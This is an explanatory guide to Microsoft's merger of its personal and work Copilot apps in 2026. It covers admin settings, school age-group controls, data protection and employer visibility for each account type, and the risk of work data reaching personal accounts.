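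Old rules against copilot.cloud.microsoft are not always mistakes, because Microsoft itself had been moving people away from that address a year earlier. Microsoft (2025) announced in August 2025 that it would redirect copilot.cloud.microsoft to m365.cloud.microsoft/chat from mid-September and retire the old address at the end of September. The change affected people who used Copilot Chat on its own page because their app didn't show it in the menu. Microsoft said that having two entry points had confused customers.

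Administrators who trimmed their lists of allowed addresses after that announcement may have removed the one they now need. Employees' bookmarks are less of a concern because Microsoft is redirecting them, as it did in 2025.

Other organisations blocked the address to keep employees from using personal accounts. Personal and work Copilot now share that address, so the block stops both. Microsoft instead recommends Tenant Restrictions, an Entra control that limits which outside accounts people can use on the organisation's devices or network.

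### Updating training material

The new name and icon are a small change for users but create more work for the people who train them. futurework.blog (2026), a practitioner's blog, points out that every screenshot, training slide and intranet page showing the old icon is now slightly out of date. The blogger needed to update their own slides before the next session.

Topedia recommends updating material that explains the difference between the two Copilot apps, because there is now only one. Replacing the pictures is not enough, since employees who learned to use one app for work and another at home now have to check which account is active. The new material should therefore cover the colours and labels in the app, and the branded footer if the organisation uses it.

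The September redesign put the app's modes in tabs (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*), so anyone who took new screenshots in August soon had to replace them. Written instructions will probably last longer than screenshots because Microsoft is still adding parts of that design.

Old web addresses are also worth searching for. According to Microsoft, office.com and microsoft365.com began redirecting to m365.cloud.microsoft in January 2025, so an intranet that nobody has checked for a few years may link to all three. These links should still work where the network allows the new address, but a page that tells employees to look for "m365" in the address bar will confuse them.

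If users don't see the new name or icon, the help desk only needs to pass on Microsoft's advice to make sure they are online and restart the app.

A short message to staff might read:

> Microsoft 365 Copilot is now called Microsoft Copilot and has a new icon and web address. You can keep using it with your work account. The app may also accept a personal account, so check that the label by your profile says "Work" before you add company material.

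### Deciding whether to allow personal accounts

Before the merger, an administrator could allow only the consumer app or only the work app. Now one app serves both kinds of account, so administrators have to decide which accounts people can sign in with. Google and Apple credentials also make it easier for employees who don't use an Outlook.com address to open a personal account at work.

There is a reasonable case for allowing personal accounts, because an employee who wants advice about a medical appointment or a job application may prefer not to ask under an account their employer controls. Microsoft says employers can't see what people do under their personal accounts, according to Office Watch.

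That assurance also explains the risk to the employer, who can't see or control a personal chat if someone pastes a customer list into it. Microsoft's consumer terms of use also limit Copilot to a person's "own personal use", so personal accounts are a poor substitute for work accounts in a company that hasn't set up Copilot for its staff.

A company that handles confidential client data will probably want to block personal accounts on its own devices, while one with less sensitive work might allow them and rely on staff training. In both cases, an administrator should try signing in with a personal account on an ordinary staff computer, because the settings may not work as expected.

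### Two phone controls that no longer work

One day after announcing the merger, Microsoft (2026) published a separate notice, MC1454386, about Copilot Chat on phones. It removed two older ways of blocking Copilot Chat in the iPhone and Android app:

- An app setting in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing phones and computers. Its full name is com.microsoft.office.officemobile.BingChatEnterprise.IsAllowed.
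- The privacy control called "Analyze content".

The change began in mid-August, and Microsoft expected to finish it by late September. It is on by default, and Microsoft says administrators don't need to do anything. That is true if they want people to have Copilot Chat on their phones. If an organisation used either control to prevent this, the affected users will get Copilot Chat back.

The change applies to people who were already allowed to use Copilot Chat on the web and on computers. A hospital that blocked Copilot Chat everywhere through the Microsoft 365 admin center should therefore see no difference. At a hospital that used only the Intune setting, nurses who could open Copilot Chat on a computer can now also open it on their work phones.

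Administrators who relied on either control should first sign in on a phone with an affected account and see whether Chat appears. If it does and they don't want it, they can use the control in the admin center called Integrated Apps. Microsoft describes it in *Manage Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat*, a guide from before the merger:

1. Open Integrated Apps in the Microsoft 365 admin center and select Copilot.
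2. Choose "Specific users/group in the organization can install".
3. Add only the people who should have Copilot. Include those with the paid Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, because a block for the whole organisation removes Copilot from them too.
4. Check Teams and Edge, which have their own settings.

Unpinning Copilot Chat no longer removes it from the Copilot app's menu, and turning off "Let users access Microsoft apps in your tenant" still leaves the Copilot app available.

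Integrated Apps controls Copilot Chat on the web, computers and phones together. An organisation that wants employees to have Copilot Chat at their desks but not on their phones therefore can't use it as a direct replacement.

### Government and other special clouds

Microsoft runs separate clouds for some customers, including US government bodies. The main government versions are Government Community Cloud (GCC), the more restricted GCC High, and a cloud for the Department of Defense (DoD).

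Customers in these special clouds could not join the early test of the desktop app in August. Microsoft said it would tell them when they could join, but it did not give a date.

It is less clear when government customers get the unified app itself. The schedule in MC1454108 describes the rollout as "worldwide", but that may not include government clouds. Microsoft's notice about phones lists "Worldwide" separately from GCC, GCC High and DoD. If Microsoft uses the word the same way in both notices, the August and September dates were only for ordinary commercial customers. Government administrators should look for a notice that names their own cloud before they plan training around those dates.

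However, Microsoft's August-to-September schedule for removing the two phone controls also includes all three government clouds, so a government body could lose its phone block before it gets the new app.

For government customers in GCC and the DoD cloud, Copilot can't search the web until an administrator turns this on, whereas most other organisations have it by default. Training material written for a private company may therefore describe answers that government employees can't get.

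### What the merger means for schools

Microsoft gave schools no separate migration guidance. In a single FAQ entry, it tells people who use Copilot "for work or school" to expect a new name, a new icon and few other changes. MC1454108 doesn't mention schools as a group. School administrators therefore have the same network, training and sign-in tasks as business administrators.

Schools also have to follow rules about licences and age that don't apply to businesses. These rules come from Microsoft's general guidance for education, most of which is older than the unified app.

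### School licences

Schools get Copilot Chat with the academic versions of Microsoft 365 and Office 365, which Microsoft calls A1, A3 and A5. It also comes with Office 365 A1 Plus and the student licences that some schools receive when they license their staff.

Schools can also buy the Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. The academic version costs $18 per user per month and is open to staff and to students aged 13 and older, according to Neowin's *Microsoft brings 365 Copilot to schools for $18/month*. Sales were due to start in December 2025.

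The April 2026 licence change for Copilot in the Office programs also applied to universities. According to the University of Arizona's *Microsoft Copilot Update*, students and employees without the paid licence lost the Copilot button in those programs, and the university wasn't offering the licence for its accounts at the time. Students could still use Copilot Chat on the web, in the app and in Outlook, but they had to leave Word to ask for help with an essay.

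### Giving students access to Copilot Chat

Students must be at least 13 to use Copilot Chat with a school account. To check this, Microsoft relies on the type of institution and each student's age group, both supplied by the school, rather than on the student's year group.

An administrator can set up access in this order:

1. Sign in to the Microsoft 365 admin center as a Global Administrator, the role with the widest powers.
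2. Go to Settings, then Org settings, then Services, and open Microsoft Education Tenant Identifier.
3. Choose K-12 for a primary or secondary school, or Higher Education for a college or university, and save.
4. In a K-12 tenant, record an age group for every student.
5. Check that each student has an eligible licence and that no other setting blocks Copilot.
6. Sign in with a test account for a teacher and another for a student, as Microsoft's *Manage Copilot Chat availability* recommends.

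The choice in the third step determines how Microsoft treats students whose age group is blank. In a K-12 tenant, it treats them as minors, who can't use Copilot. In a Higher Education tenant, it treats them as adults, who can use Copilot if they have the right licence.

A college that also runs a primary school in the same tenant might wrongly choose Higher Education because most of its students are adults. The primary school children would then count as adults too, until somebody recorded their ages.

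### How schools record a student's age

Each school account in Entra has an ageGroup field. *Step 9* of Microsoft's setup guide for schools lists three values for it. The table shows what each value means for students in a K-12 tenant.

| Value | Usual age | Can the student use Copilot? |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under 13 | No |
| NotAdult | 13 to 17 | Yes |
| Adult | 18 and over | Yes |
| Blank | Any | No, until the school sets a value |

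The value names are easy to misread. A 15-year-old is a minor in the ordinary sense but needs the value NotAdult, so a school that marks everyone under 18 as Minor will lock out the teenagers among them.

Schools can set the age group for many students at once. An administrator opens the Microsoft Education page in the admin center's Org settings and downloads a list of users as a spreadsheet from the "Manage student age groups" section. They keep the username and age group columns, fill in the values and upload the file again. For a single student, it is quicker to change the value in the Entra admin center, under Parental Controls in the user's properties. Larger schools can manage the values in bulk with School Data Sync or PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool.

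The field holds an age group, not a date of birth, so someone has to change it when a student turns 13. A school could update everyone's age group at the start of each term.

Younger students have a second field, for parental consent. In the guide *Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat for Students 13+*, Microsoft employee jseghersMSFT (2025) tells schools to set this field to "Granted" or "NotRequired" for students aged 12 and under. These students still can't use Copilot, because Microsoft blocks every student whose age group is Minor.

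Under that guide, an administrator at a K-12 school asked whether students would still be blocked if the school had never filled in the age field. Microsoft's later instructions indicate that they would. A school that wants to keep Copilot away from all its students can therefore leave the field blank, but if it needs the age groups for something else, it would have to block Copilot another way.

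Students who are too young don't see Chat in the app's menu. If they open its address directly, they see a message that they aren't eligible (Microsoft, 2026). When a 14-year-old reports this message, the age field is the first thing to check.

Students who have access may also find the Study and Learn Agent in the app. It is on by default for schools, according to Microsoft's *Role-based onboarding with the Study and Learn Agent*, so teachers should know about it before their students find it.

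### When a student switches to a personal account

Personal accounts have their own age limit. Microsoft requires users of the new app to be at least 13, and some countries set a higher age, up to 18 according to the consumer terms. An older version of Microsoft's rules added that parents could not consent to an exception.

*Safe Participation Framework* (Jackson and Benn, 2026) reported in September that Microsoft restricts access to Copilot for children under the age limit. But school accounts rely on an age group that the school records, while for personal accounts Microsoft may ask the user for a birthday and country. A 12-year-old whom the school has blocked could try a personal account with a false birthday, and the school's age settings would not prevent it.

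For a 14-year-old who is old enough for both, switching to a personal account on a school laptop has advantages and disadvantages:

| | School account | Personal account |
|---|---|---|
| After leaving school | The school can close the account | The student keeps the account and its chats |
| Study and Learn Agent | Included | Not included through the school's licence |
| Copilot in Word and Excel | Needs the paid school licence | Needs a home subscription, and age limits apply |
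| Adverts | Outside the rules for personal accounts | Possible, based on the current chat |
| Who can set limits | The school | Parents, with Microsoft Family Safety or the device's own controls |

The student gains an account that belongs to them but loses the school's tools and supervision, as well as enterprise data protection. Teenagers with personal accounts still have some protections. Microsoft doesn't show them personalised adverts or use their past conversations to personalise answers.

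Microsoft promised not to use young people's conversations in the old consumer app to train AI models. The equivalent page for the new app doesn't include that promise. This doesn't prove that Microsoft has started using them, but schools should check before repeating the old promise to parents.

Parents can block Copilot, limit the hours when a child can use it, or turn off features such as image generation. They have to add the child to their family group before they can use some of these controls. Teachers can't do this for them, so a school that doesn't want students to use personal Copilot on its laptops has to block personal accounts there.

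Students should use their school account for schoolwork, because the school can then set the rules and help when something goes wrong. If a student also has old chats in the consumer app, the 31 December deadline applies to those chats, and the student or a parent has to meet it because the school can't move them.

### Consumers, businesses and schools compared

Microsoft confirms the December deadline on its privacy page for the old consumer app, and its guide to the new app lists the agreements that cover personal accounts. The deadline and those agreements apply only to the consumer column below.

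| | Consumer | Business | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The account owner signs in to the new app by 31 December 2026 | Administrators check the network, phone controls, training material and personal sign-in | Administrators do the same, and also set the type of school and students' age groups |
| What moves | Chats, images and most other content; files go to OneDrive | The web address; Microsoft announced no move of work chats or files | The web address; Microsoft announced no move of school chats or files |
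| Who sets the rules | Microsoft, through its Services Agreement and Copilot Terms of Use; parents can add limits for children | The organisation, through the controls Microsoft provides | The school, within Microsoft's age limits |

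## How each account's data is stored, used and protected

Microsoft promises that a user's questions and files do not flow between personal accounts and work or school accounts. But how well Microsoft protects them, and who can read them, depends on the type of account.

### What "data does not flow" means

Microsoft's promise to keep the accounts separate covers data that a user enters. A question typed under a work account should not appear in the user's personal chat list, and Copilot should not use it when answering under the personal account. The same applies to questions typed under the personal account.

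Microsoft separates personal accounts from work and school accounts starting at sign-in, where Entra ID checks work and school accounts and a different Microsoft system checks personal ones. Microsoft also uses Entra permissions to keep one organisation's data apart from another's.

Copilot keeps work chats in the employee's mailbox and uploaded files in their work OneDrive, both inside the organisation's tenant. Personal chats and files stay with the personal Microsoft account. The organisation's contract with Microsoft covers the work account, while the individual accepts Microsoft's consumer terms for the personal one.

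The promise doesn't stop users from copying a work answer into a personal chat themselves.

Keeping the accounts separate doesn't make either one private. If a student asks about a health problem under her school account, she can expect the question to stay out of her personal account, but the school may be able to find it. If she asks under her personal account, the question stays out of the school's Copilot records, but Microsoft may use it to choose an advert.

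### Which privacy page to read

Microsoft's FAQ on the merger directs users to two privacy pages, but one of them is the wrong page for the Copilot app.

The relevant document for people with work or school accounts is "Data protection when using Microsoft Copilot Chat for work or school". Microsoft has updated it for the new name and says in it that data protection in Copilot Chat hasn't changed.

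For personal accounts, the right starting point is "Microsoft Copilot for individuals: your data, privacy, and responsible AI". The FAQ instead names "Copilot in Microsoft 365 apps for home: your data and privacy", which Microsoft says covers Copilot only in programs such as Word and Excel. That page doesn't explain the app's adverts or memory.

Microsoft still publishes the privacy FAQ for the old consumer app, which has different rules on AI training. A user who finds it through a search engine could easily mistake it for the current one.

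### Enterprise data protection

Enterprise data protection applies automatically when someone uses Copilot with a work or school account, even without the paid licence. Microsoft says this gives prompts and answers the same contractual protection as an organisation's emails and SharePoint files.

Microsoft acts as a data processor, which means it handles the data on the organisation's behalf and only as the organisation instructs. The Product Terms and the Data Protection Addendum set out these duties, and Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* make the addendum part of its customer agreements.

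Microsoft doesn't use prompts, answers or the organisation's files to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind Copilot. Some of those models come from OpenAI, but Microsoft runs them on its own servers and says OpenAI doesn't receive customer data. That statement doesn't cover other companies' models, such as Anthropic's, which administrators can also allow.

Microsoft may use optional feedback to improve Copilot, though not to train foundation models. When something goes wrong, administrators can also send Microsoft diagnostic logs containing a user's prompts and answers. According to Microsoft, these logs can include samples of related content, and sending them temporarily overrides the user's feedback setting.

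Microsoft encrypts the data in storage and as it crosses the network, which protects it from someone who steals a disk or intercepts the traffic. The organisation's administrators can still search chats.

The organisation decides how long to keep chats. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* explains that Copilot stores chats in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, and that administrators must select Copilot when they create or edit a retention policy. So an older email policy doesn't automatically cover Copilot chats.

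Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that retention policies that included Copilot had not consistently covered all its Copilot apps, so they could miss some chats. It expected to finish correcting this by 22 June 2026. Organisations that need complete records from before that date may need to check for gaps.

Administrators can search these records with Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for managing and protecting an organisation's data. Microsoft describes two main ways to do this:

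- **Audit logs** record when and where someone used Copilot and which files it opened.
- **eDiscovery**, a search tool for legal cases and investigations, finds words in the prompts and answers. The organisation can export the results or place them on hold so that nobody can delete them.

Microsoft's August 2026 guidance still limits Copilot to files an employee can already open, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*. But if someone mistakenly shares a salary file with the whole company, Copilot can find it for any licensed employee who asks.

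### When Copilot searches the web

Web searches have weaker protection than the rest of a work chat. Copilot turns the question into a few search terms and sends them to Bing without the user's or organisation's name. Microsoft says it doesn't share these searches with advertisers or use them to train its foundation models.

Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* gives the example of an employee who mentions a possible acquisition of a company called Fabrikam and asks for a summary of its finances. Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", so Bing receives the company's name but not the plan to buy it. But Copilot may send a very short prompt to Bing in full. It can also add terms from an uploaded file to the search if it needs them to interpret the question.

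Microsoft is an independent data controller for these web searches, meaning it decides how to handle the data, under its consumer Services Agreement and privacy statement. Its commitment to process European customers' data within the EU doesn't cover the searches, and neither does its support for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital should therefore keep patients' details out of any question that might lead to a web search.

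Administrators can turn web search off for everyone or for selected groups. In August, Microsoft was rolling out a control that stops Copilot from using sensitive data in web searches (Microsoft, 2026). Users can see the exact search terms for 24 hours in the sources under an answer, except when they use Copilot inside Word or PowerPoint.

### How Microsoft uses personal data

In the old consumer app, Microsoft used conversations, including voice chats and uploaded files, to train its AI models unless the user had opted out or belonged to an excluded group. In the new app, Microsoft says it doesn't use prompts, answers or file contents to train foundation models. This applies to users of all ages, so teenagers no longer need the separate promise they had before.

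The new app's privacy settings don't include a training opt-out. People who object to training can opt out in the old app if they still have it. The opt-out applies only to future conversations, so Microsoft may already have used earlier ones, and moving them to the new app doesn't undo that.

Other uses of personal data continue, and the user can control most of them. Microsoft puts these switches under Settings, then Personalization:

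| Setting | What it does | What turning it off leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Lets Copilot remember details such as goals and favourite topics | Memories it has already saved |
| One shared experience | Lets Copilot, Bing, Edge and MSN use each other's data to personalise what they show | Personalised adverts, which have their own switch |
| Allow ads personalization | Lets Microsoft use chat history and memories to choose adverts | General adverts, which Microsoft chooses from the current chat |
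| Web search | Lets Copilot look for current information online | Answers that don't need a web search |

People who used the old app may misunderstand the first setting, because turning personalisation off in that app made Copilot forget what it had remembered. In the new app, the user also has to select "Manage" and then "Delete all memories" to do this.

Microsoft has planned a similar memory for work accounts and scheduled the general release of a version based on chat history for mid-September 2026 (Microsoft, 2025). If the separation works as promised, neither account's memory should affect answers in the other.

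The second setting matters because the promise of separation doesn't apply to Microsoft's consumer products. If someone discusses a holiday with Copilot under a personal account, Bing and MSN can show them related content. People without a Microsoft 365 subscription may see adverts in Copilot.

The old app kept conversations for 18 months by default. Microsoft's privacy controls page for the new app gives no time limit, so the safest assumption is that chats stay until the user deletes them. Deleting a chat may not remove its files from OneDrive, so users may want to check there too.

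Xcelcor found no export tool for chats, but according to Microsoft's page on activity history, users can export their whole history from their Microsoft account's privacy dashboard.

Microsoft automatically scans uploaded files for signs of illegal activity or malicious code, according to its Transparency Note for personal accounts (Microsoft, 2026). It also checks images for child sexual abuse and reports apparent cases to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Human reviewers also read some conversations in the old app, but it is unclear whether they still do in the new one.

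### One salary spreadsheet, two accounts

Priya works in payroll. She uploads a spreadsheet of her colleagues' names, jobs and salaries, and asks Copilot which department's pay has risen fastest.

| | Under her work account | Under her personal account |
|---|---|---|
| Where the spreadsheet goes | A folder called Microsoft Copilot Chat Files in her work OneDrive | Probably her personal OneDrive |
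| Where the question and answer go | Her work chat list and a hidden folder in her work mailbox | The chat history of her Microsoft account |
| Who can read them | Priya and administrators with permission to search | Priya, and Microsoft within its consumer terms |
| Can they train a foundation model? | No | No, if she uses the new app |
| When she leaves the company | She loses access when the company closes the account, and the company decides what to keep | She keeps them, and the company can't delete them |

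New uploads probably go to the personal OneDrive. Microsoft's FAQ says that files from the old app moved there, but it doesn't say where new uploads are stored.

Microsoft can't train a foundation model on the spreadsheet in either account, but the file still isn't safe in Priya's personal account. Her employer can't control who opens that copy or search it if an employee complains about a leak. When she leaves, the company can only take legal action or ask her to delete the file.

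Under the work account, the spreadsheet also remains after the conversation ends. Microsoft says Copilot Chat doesn't keep a document after the chat session ends, but it also says on the same page that uploaded files go to the user's work OneDrive. Copilot probably discards its working copy while the OneDrive copy remains. Priya should delete that copy too if she no longer needs it, although a retention policy may preserve it for the company.

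The company may still need Priya's Copilot records after she leaves, for example in a dispute over pay, so it should check its retention settings before deleting her account.

Her question doesn't need a web search. If she then asks whether the salaries are competitive, Copilot may search Bing for job titles from the spreadsheet.

### What an employer can see

Employees using a work account should assume that their employer can read their questions and Copilot's answers. The employer can also set up Communication Compliance, a Purview tool that automatically flags risky or inappropriate prompts. The available tools depend on the organisation's subscription.

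Not every manager can browse an employee's chats. Microsoft says that neither users nor administrators can open the hidden mailbox folder directly, and that compliance administrators search it with eDiscovery tools. A manager without that role would normally have to ask someone who has it. Copilot's ordinary usage reports show figures such as the number of active users and prompts.

Deleting a chat may not remove the employer's copy, because a retention policy can preserve it. Copilot is also not a reliable source on what it records. When Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2024) asked Copilot whether it created compliance records, it said no, although Microsoft had announced months earlier that it kept Copilot prompts and answers for eDiscovery.

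According to Office Watch, Microsoft says employers can't see activity in personal accounts. Microsoft's FAQ on the merger and its August notice to administrators don't include this assurance. It is consistent with the separation they describe, because an employer's administrators can't access the chat history of a personal Microsoft account.

But an employer can, in at least some circumstances, keep its own record of what an employee typed into personal Copilot. Microsoft lists "Microsoft Copilot (consumer version)" among the AI apps that Purview retention policies can cover, along with ChatGPT and Google Gemini, and these policies cover both prompts and answers.

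Those records could end up in the employee's work mailbox. Microsoft said in January 2025 that Purview stores messages from AI apps in a hidden folder there. If the same is true of consumer Copilot messages, a personal question could end up in the employer's records without Copilot moving anything between the accounts.

That list includes consumer Copilot, but employers don't necessarily collect these chats. An organisation can retain a conversation only if it has first captured it, most likely through a device, browser or network it manages. Other monitoring software can record the screen or keystrokes whichever account is active.

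The reported assurance is therefore reasonable for Copilot's own records, but not for everything an employee does on a work computer. Someone who wants to ask about a medical problem without their employer knowing should use a personal account on their own device, preferably off the office network.

### The evidence for these promises

Organisations have stronger evidence than individuals of how Microsoft protects their data. Their contracts set out Microsoft's duties and give them a legal claim if Microsoft fails to meet those duties. Microsoft also cites ISO/IEC 27018, an international code of practice for protecting personal data in the cloud. In a template for public bodies that need to assess Copilot's privacy risks, Microsoft (2025) explains that customers can read audit guidance and ISO reports on its Service Trust Portal.

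An organisation that relies on one of these reports should check its date and the services it covers. A report from before August 2026 can support Microsoft's general claims about storage and security, but it can't show that the unified app's account switcher keeps each account's data separate.

For personal accounts, Microsoft's consumer terms and help pages explain its policies but don't provide independent evidence that it follows them. The Transparency Note describes tests Microsoft ran before release, including attempts to make Copilot produce harmful content, but it doesn't mention a test of the boundary between personal and work accounts.

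None of this is an independent test of the boundary in the unified app, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Microsoft has published one. Adam Fowler IT's August test of the account switcher didn't check whether data crossed between accounts.

An administrator can run a small test of whether Copilot keeps the two accounts separate, without using real company data. They could enter an invented project name under a work account, switch to a personal account and ask Copilot about it, then repeat the test in the other direction. If Copilot recognises the name, the separation has failed. If it doesn't, the separation worked in that test, but other features could behave differently.

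## Where work content can still meet a personal account

Microsoft keeps personal and work chats separate, but work content can still meet a personal account in other ways. Microsoft deliberately lets employees use Copilot from a personal subscription on work documents. Employees can also paste work material into a personal chat, and features of Windows and the Edge browser can pick up what is on the screen.

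### Using a home subscription on a work document

Helen, the bookkeeper who pays for Microsoft 365 Family, opens a supplier's contract in Word at the office. Her employer hasn't bought her a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence, but if she has added her personal account to Word, she can use the Copilot from her home subscription to summarise the contract. Microsoft calls this multiple account access.

Helen's work account opens the contract, so she still needs her employer's permission to see it. Her personal account only shows that she has paid for Copilot. Baroudi (2025) explains in *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work*, a post on Microsoft's blog, that the personal account gains no access to the file. Copilot can't use anything that Helen's work account can't open.

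The account that opens the file also determines how Microsoft protects it, so the contract gets enterprise data protection whichever account supplies Copilot. If Helen's employer has turned off web search for her, her home subscription doesn't turn it back on. According to Baroudi, the employer can also audit what she asks, even though she pays for Copilot herself.

Enterprise data protection depends on the account, not on what the file contains. If Helen saves a copy of the contract to her personal OneDrive and opens it from there, it opens under her personal account, so by Microsoft's rule the protection wouldn't cover that copy.

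To set this up, an employee selects their profile at the top of an Office program and then "Add an account". It works in the desktop versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, OneNote and Outlook, although Windows users need the new Outlook. Support is less consistent on phones and tablets. Excel supports it on the iPad but not on phones, while Word supports it on phones but not on the iPad. The web versions didn't support it when Baroudi wrote in October 2025.

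Multiple account access is a feature of the Office programs and is separate from the account switcher in Copilot. The unified Copilot app isn't on Microsoft's list of supported apps.

### What the home subscription can do

A home subscription gives an employee less than a licence from the organisation does. The main difference is access to Microsoft Graph, the service that connects Copilot to the organisation's files, mail and meetings. Microsoft compares the two like this:

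| Task | Home subscription | Organisation's Microsoft 365 Copilot licence |
|---|---|---|
| Use the organisation's Microsoft Graph | No | Yes |
| Answer questions about the open document and help edit it | Yes | Yes |
| Answer questions about other documents | No | Yes |
| Answer questions from the web, if web search is on | Yes | Yes |
| Write a draft based on specific documents the user can open | Yes | Yes |

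The last row conflicts with Baroudi's statement that Copilot can work only with the open document. According to the table, Helen can't ask what last year's contract said about late payment, but she can ask for a renewal letter based on that contract. Microsoft repeats the table in its instructions for users, so the table is probably more reliable.

Home subscriptions also have usage limits, which vary by plan. An employee who relies on a home subscription at work could use up an allowance they also want at home.

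Multiple account access has probably become more attractive since Microsoft restricted Copilot in the Office programs in April 2026. One way for employees to get it back is to pay for a home subscription themselves.

### Turning multiple account access off

The feature is on by default for commercial customers. Microsoft (2025) announced it to administrators in January 2025 and planned to release it that March. The policy for blocking it became available on 30 January, so administrators had about a month to decide whether to use it. Microsoft (2025) changed the timetable in May, then revised the notice in October when it announced changes to its home subscriptions.

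An administrator who doesn't want the feature should:

1. Open Cloud Policy, Microsoft's online service for managing Office settings.
2. Find "Multiple account access to Copilot for work documents".
3. Disable it for everyone or for selected groups. Leaving it unconfigured allows the feature.
4. Open a work file with a test account that has only a home subscription. Copilot should either be missing or show an error.

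The feature is always off in the GCC, GCC High and DoD clouds, and in the version of Microsoft 365 that 21Vianet operates in China. GCC administrators can see the policy, but changing it has no effect.

Disabling the policy stops employees from using a home subscription on work files, but not from pasting text from those files into a personal chat.

### Why some administrators object

Baroudi defends the feature by arguing that employees already bring their own AI tools to work, including some that nobody has checked, and that Copilot with the company's own protections is safer than those tools. Neowin's *Microsoft is endorsing the use of personal Copilot in workplaces* reported the same reasoning, along with administrators' frustration.

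One reader who commented on Baroudi's post liked the idea and compared it to buying a better headset than the one the office supplies. Others objected, for different reasons:

- Two thought organisations should have to turn the feature on, not off. One of them suspected that it helps Microsoft compete with ChatGPT and Gemini more than it helps businesses.
- Another thought that IT departments, not Microsoft, should decide which AI tools employees use.
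- A commenter whose organisation had disabled the feature "almost immediately" called it unfair to staff. Employees might feel they had to spend their own money to keep up with colleagues, and managers would find it harder to compare their performance.

A Microsoft employee replied that administrators can turn the feature off. That answers the complaint about losing control, but not the complaint that the feature is on by default, because an administrator who missed the notice would have had it on without choosing it.

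These few comments come from people who chose to write, so they don't show how common each view is. Microsoft has the better argument on data protection, if the feature works as described. The fairness objection is harder to answer, because no security setting changes who pays. If a job depends on Copilot in Word, the employer should buy the licence.

### How often employees use personal AI accounts

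Pasting work text into a personal chat is riskier than using a home subscription on a work file, because the text leaves the employer's control. Even people who should know better can do this. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) describes a US official who put internal documents from the government's cybersecurity agency into a public AI tool while doing routine work.

Security companies have measured how often employees use personal AI accounts, though not how often they do so by mistake.

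Netskope, which sells cloud security tools, found that 47% of people using AI at work used personal AI apps, down from 78% a year earlier. The share using accounts their organisation managed rose from 25% to 62%. Netskope drew on anonymised usage records from millions of people between October 2024 and October 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026).

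Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a higher figure, with 67% of users reaching AI services from company devices through non-company accounts, slightly down from the year before. The share of employees who regularly used AI meanwhile grew from 15% to 45%. The report's data covers October 2024 to November 2025.

Akamai counted conversations instead of people, using data from LayerX, a security company it had recently bought. About 47% of AI conversations at work took place under personal identities. The share was more than 60% for the consumer version of Copilot and under 10% for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

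The figures differ partly because the companies measured different things. Akamai's count, for example, gives more weight to someone who chats with AI all day than to someone who tries it once. Netskope and Akamai also sell products that address this risk, so they have a reason to emphasise it. Even so, all three found that personal accounts were common at work.

Employees send sensitive material to AI tools. Verizon examined 858,440 incidents in which security software detected data going to AI tools the organisation didn't trust. Source code was the most common type, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of policy violations.

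Netskope counted an average of 223 data policy violations per organisation each month, twice as many as a year earlier. The number of people using AI had tripled over the same period, so violations per user seem to have fallen. Netskope warns against taking much comfort from this, because half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policies for AI apps and may not detect what their employees send.

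### Whether one app makes mistakes more likely

Office Watch's warning about pasting into the wrong account is plausible, because an employee can easily forget to switch back.

But the two old apps were also easy to confuse, and the unified app shows more clearly which account is active. It also puts the approved work chat in the same app that employees might open for personal use, so they have less reason to use a personal account for work.

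Netskope found that personal use fell as more people got managed accounts, which suggests that a good work option draws people away from personal accounts. But it also found that the share of people who switch between the two rose from 4% to 9%, and these people are the most likely to end up in the wrong account.

Akamai's figures for Copilot are mildly reassuring. More than 90% of workplace conversations in Microsoft 365 Copilot took place under corporate accounts, even though the app already accepted personal ones. However, that was before Microsoft unified the apps, when many people who wanted personal Copilot at work used a separate app.

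None of these studies measured the unified app. Verizon's and Netskope's data ended months before the merger, and Akamai still counted the two versions of Copilot separately. The merger will probably reduce deliberate use of personal accounts for work but make accidental use more likely among people who keep both accounts in the app. An employee who has added only a work account can't make this mistake there.

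Anyone who notices they have pasted work material into a personal chat should tell their employer, then delete the chat and any file they uploaded.

### What data loss prevention can catch

Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive content, such as card numbers or files labelled confidential, and records or blocks attempts to send it somewhere the organisation doesn't trust. Microsoft includes DLP in Purview. On managed Windows devices, it can check several ways of sharing content with AI:

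- **Pasting.** When someone pastes text into a website in a supported browser, Microsoft can inspect the text and apply the organisation's restrictions, wherever the text came from.
- **Typing.** Edge for Business, the work version of Microsoft's browser, can check prompts as people enter them. Microsoft began with a few consumer AI apps, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and Microsoft later announced support for more.
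- **Uploading.** Edge can also record or block file uploads to consumer AI apps, based on a file's size, type or contents, according to a notice from Microsoft (2025).

Switching to another browser doesn't necessarily avoid these checks. If someone tries to send text to an unmanaged app from an unsupported browser, Microsoft can block the attempt and redirect them to Edge. The organisation needs a licence that covers this, such as Microsoft 365 E5 or Business Premium.

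DLP works best on content with a recognisable pattern. It could catch a payroll spreadsheet full of bank details, but it would probably miss a sentence about plans to close the Leeds office. Akamai points out that employees often give AI tools snippets, screenshots and follow-up questions that look harmless one at a time but reveal a lot together.

In the unified app, a rule based only on the web address can't tell personal Copilot from work Copilot. The protections built into Edge may not cover the Copilot desktop and phone apps. Administrators should test each version with invented card numbers under a personal account before they rely on DLP. They can't expect DLP to catch anything on an employee's own unmanaged computer.

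These controls are easy to confuse with Microsoft's separate DLP policy for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which stops the organisation's own Copilot from using protected content in its answers but doesn't stop anyone from pasting that content into a personal chat. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that administrators can now add their own link to the message employees see when the policy blocks content.

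### Recall snapshots

Recall is a feature of Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with extra hardware for running AI. It regularly saves pictures of the screen, called snapshots, so that users can search for things they saw earlier. Recall takes snapshots whichever Copilot account is active, so work and personal chats can end up in the same timeline.

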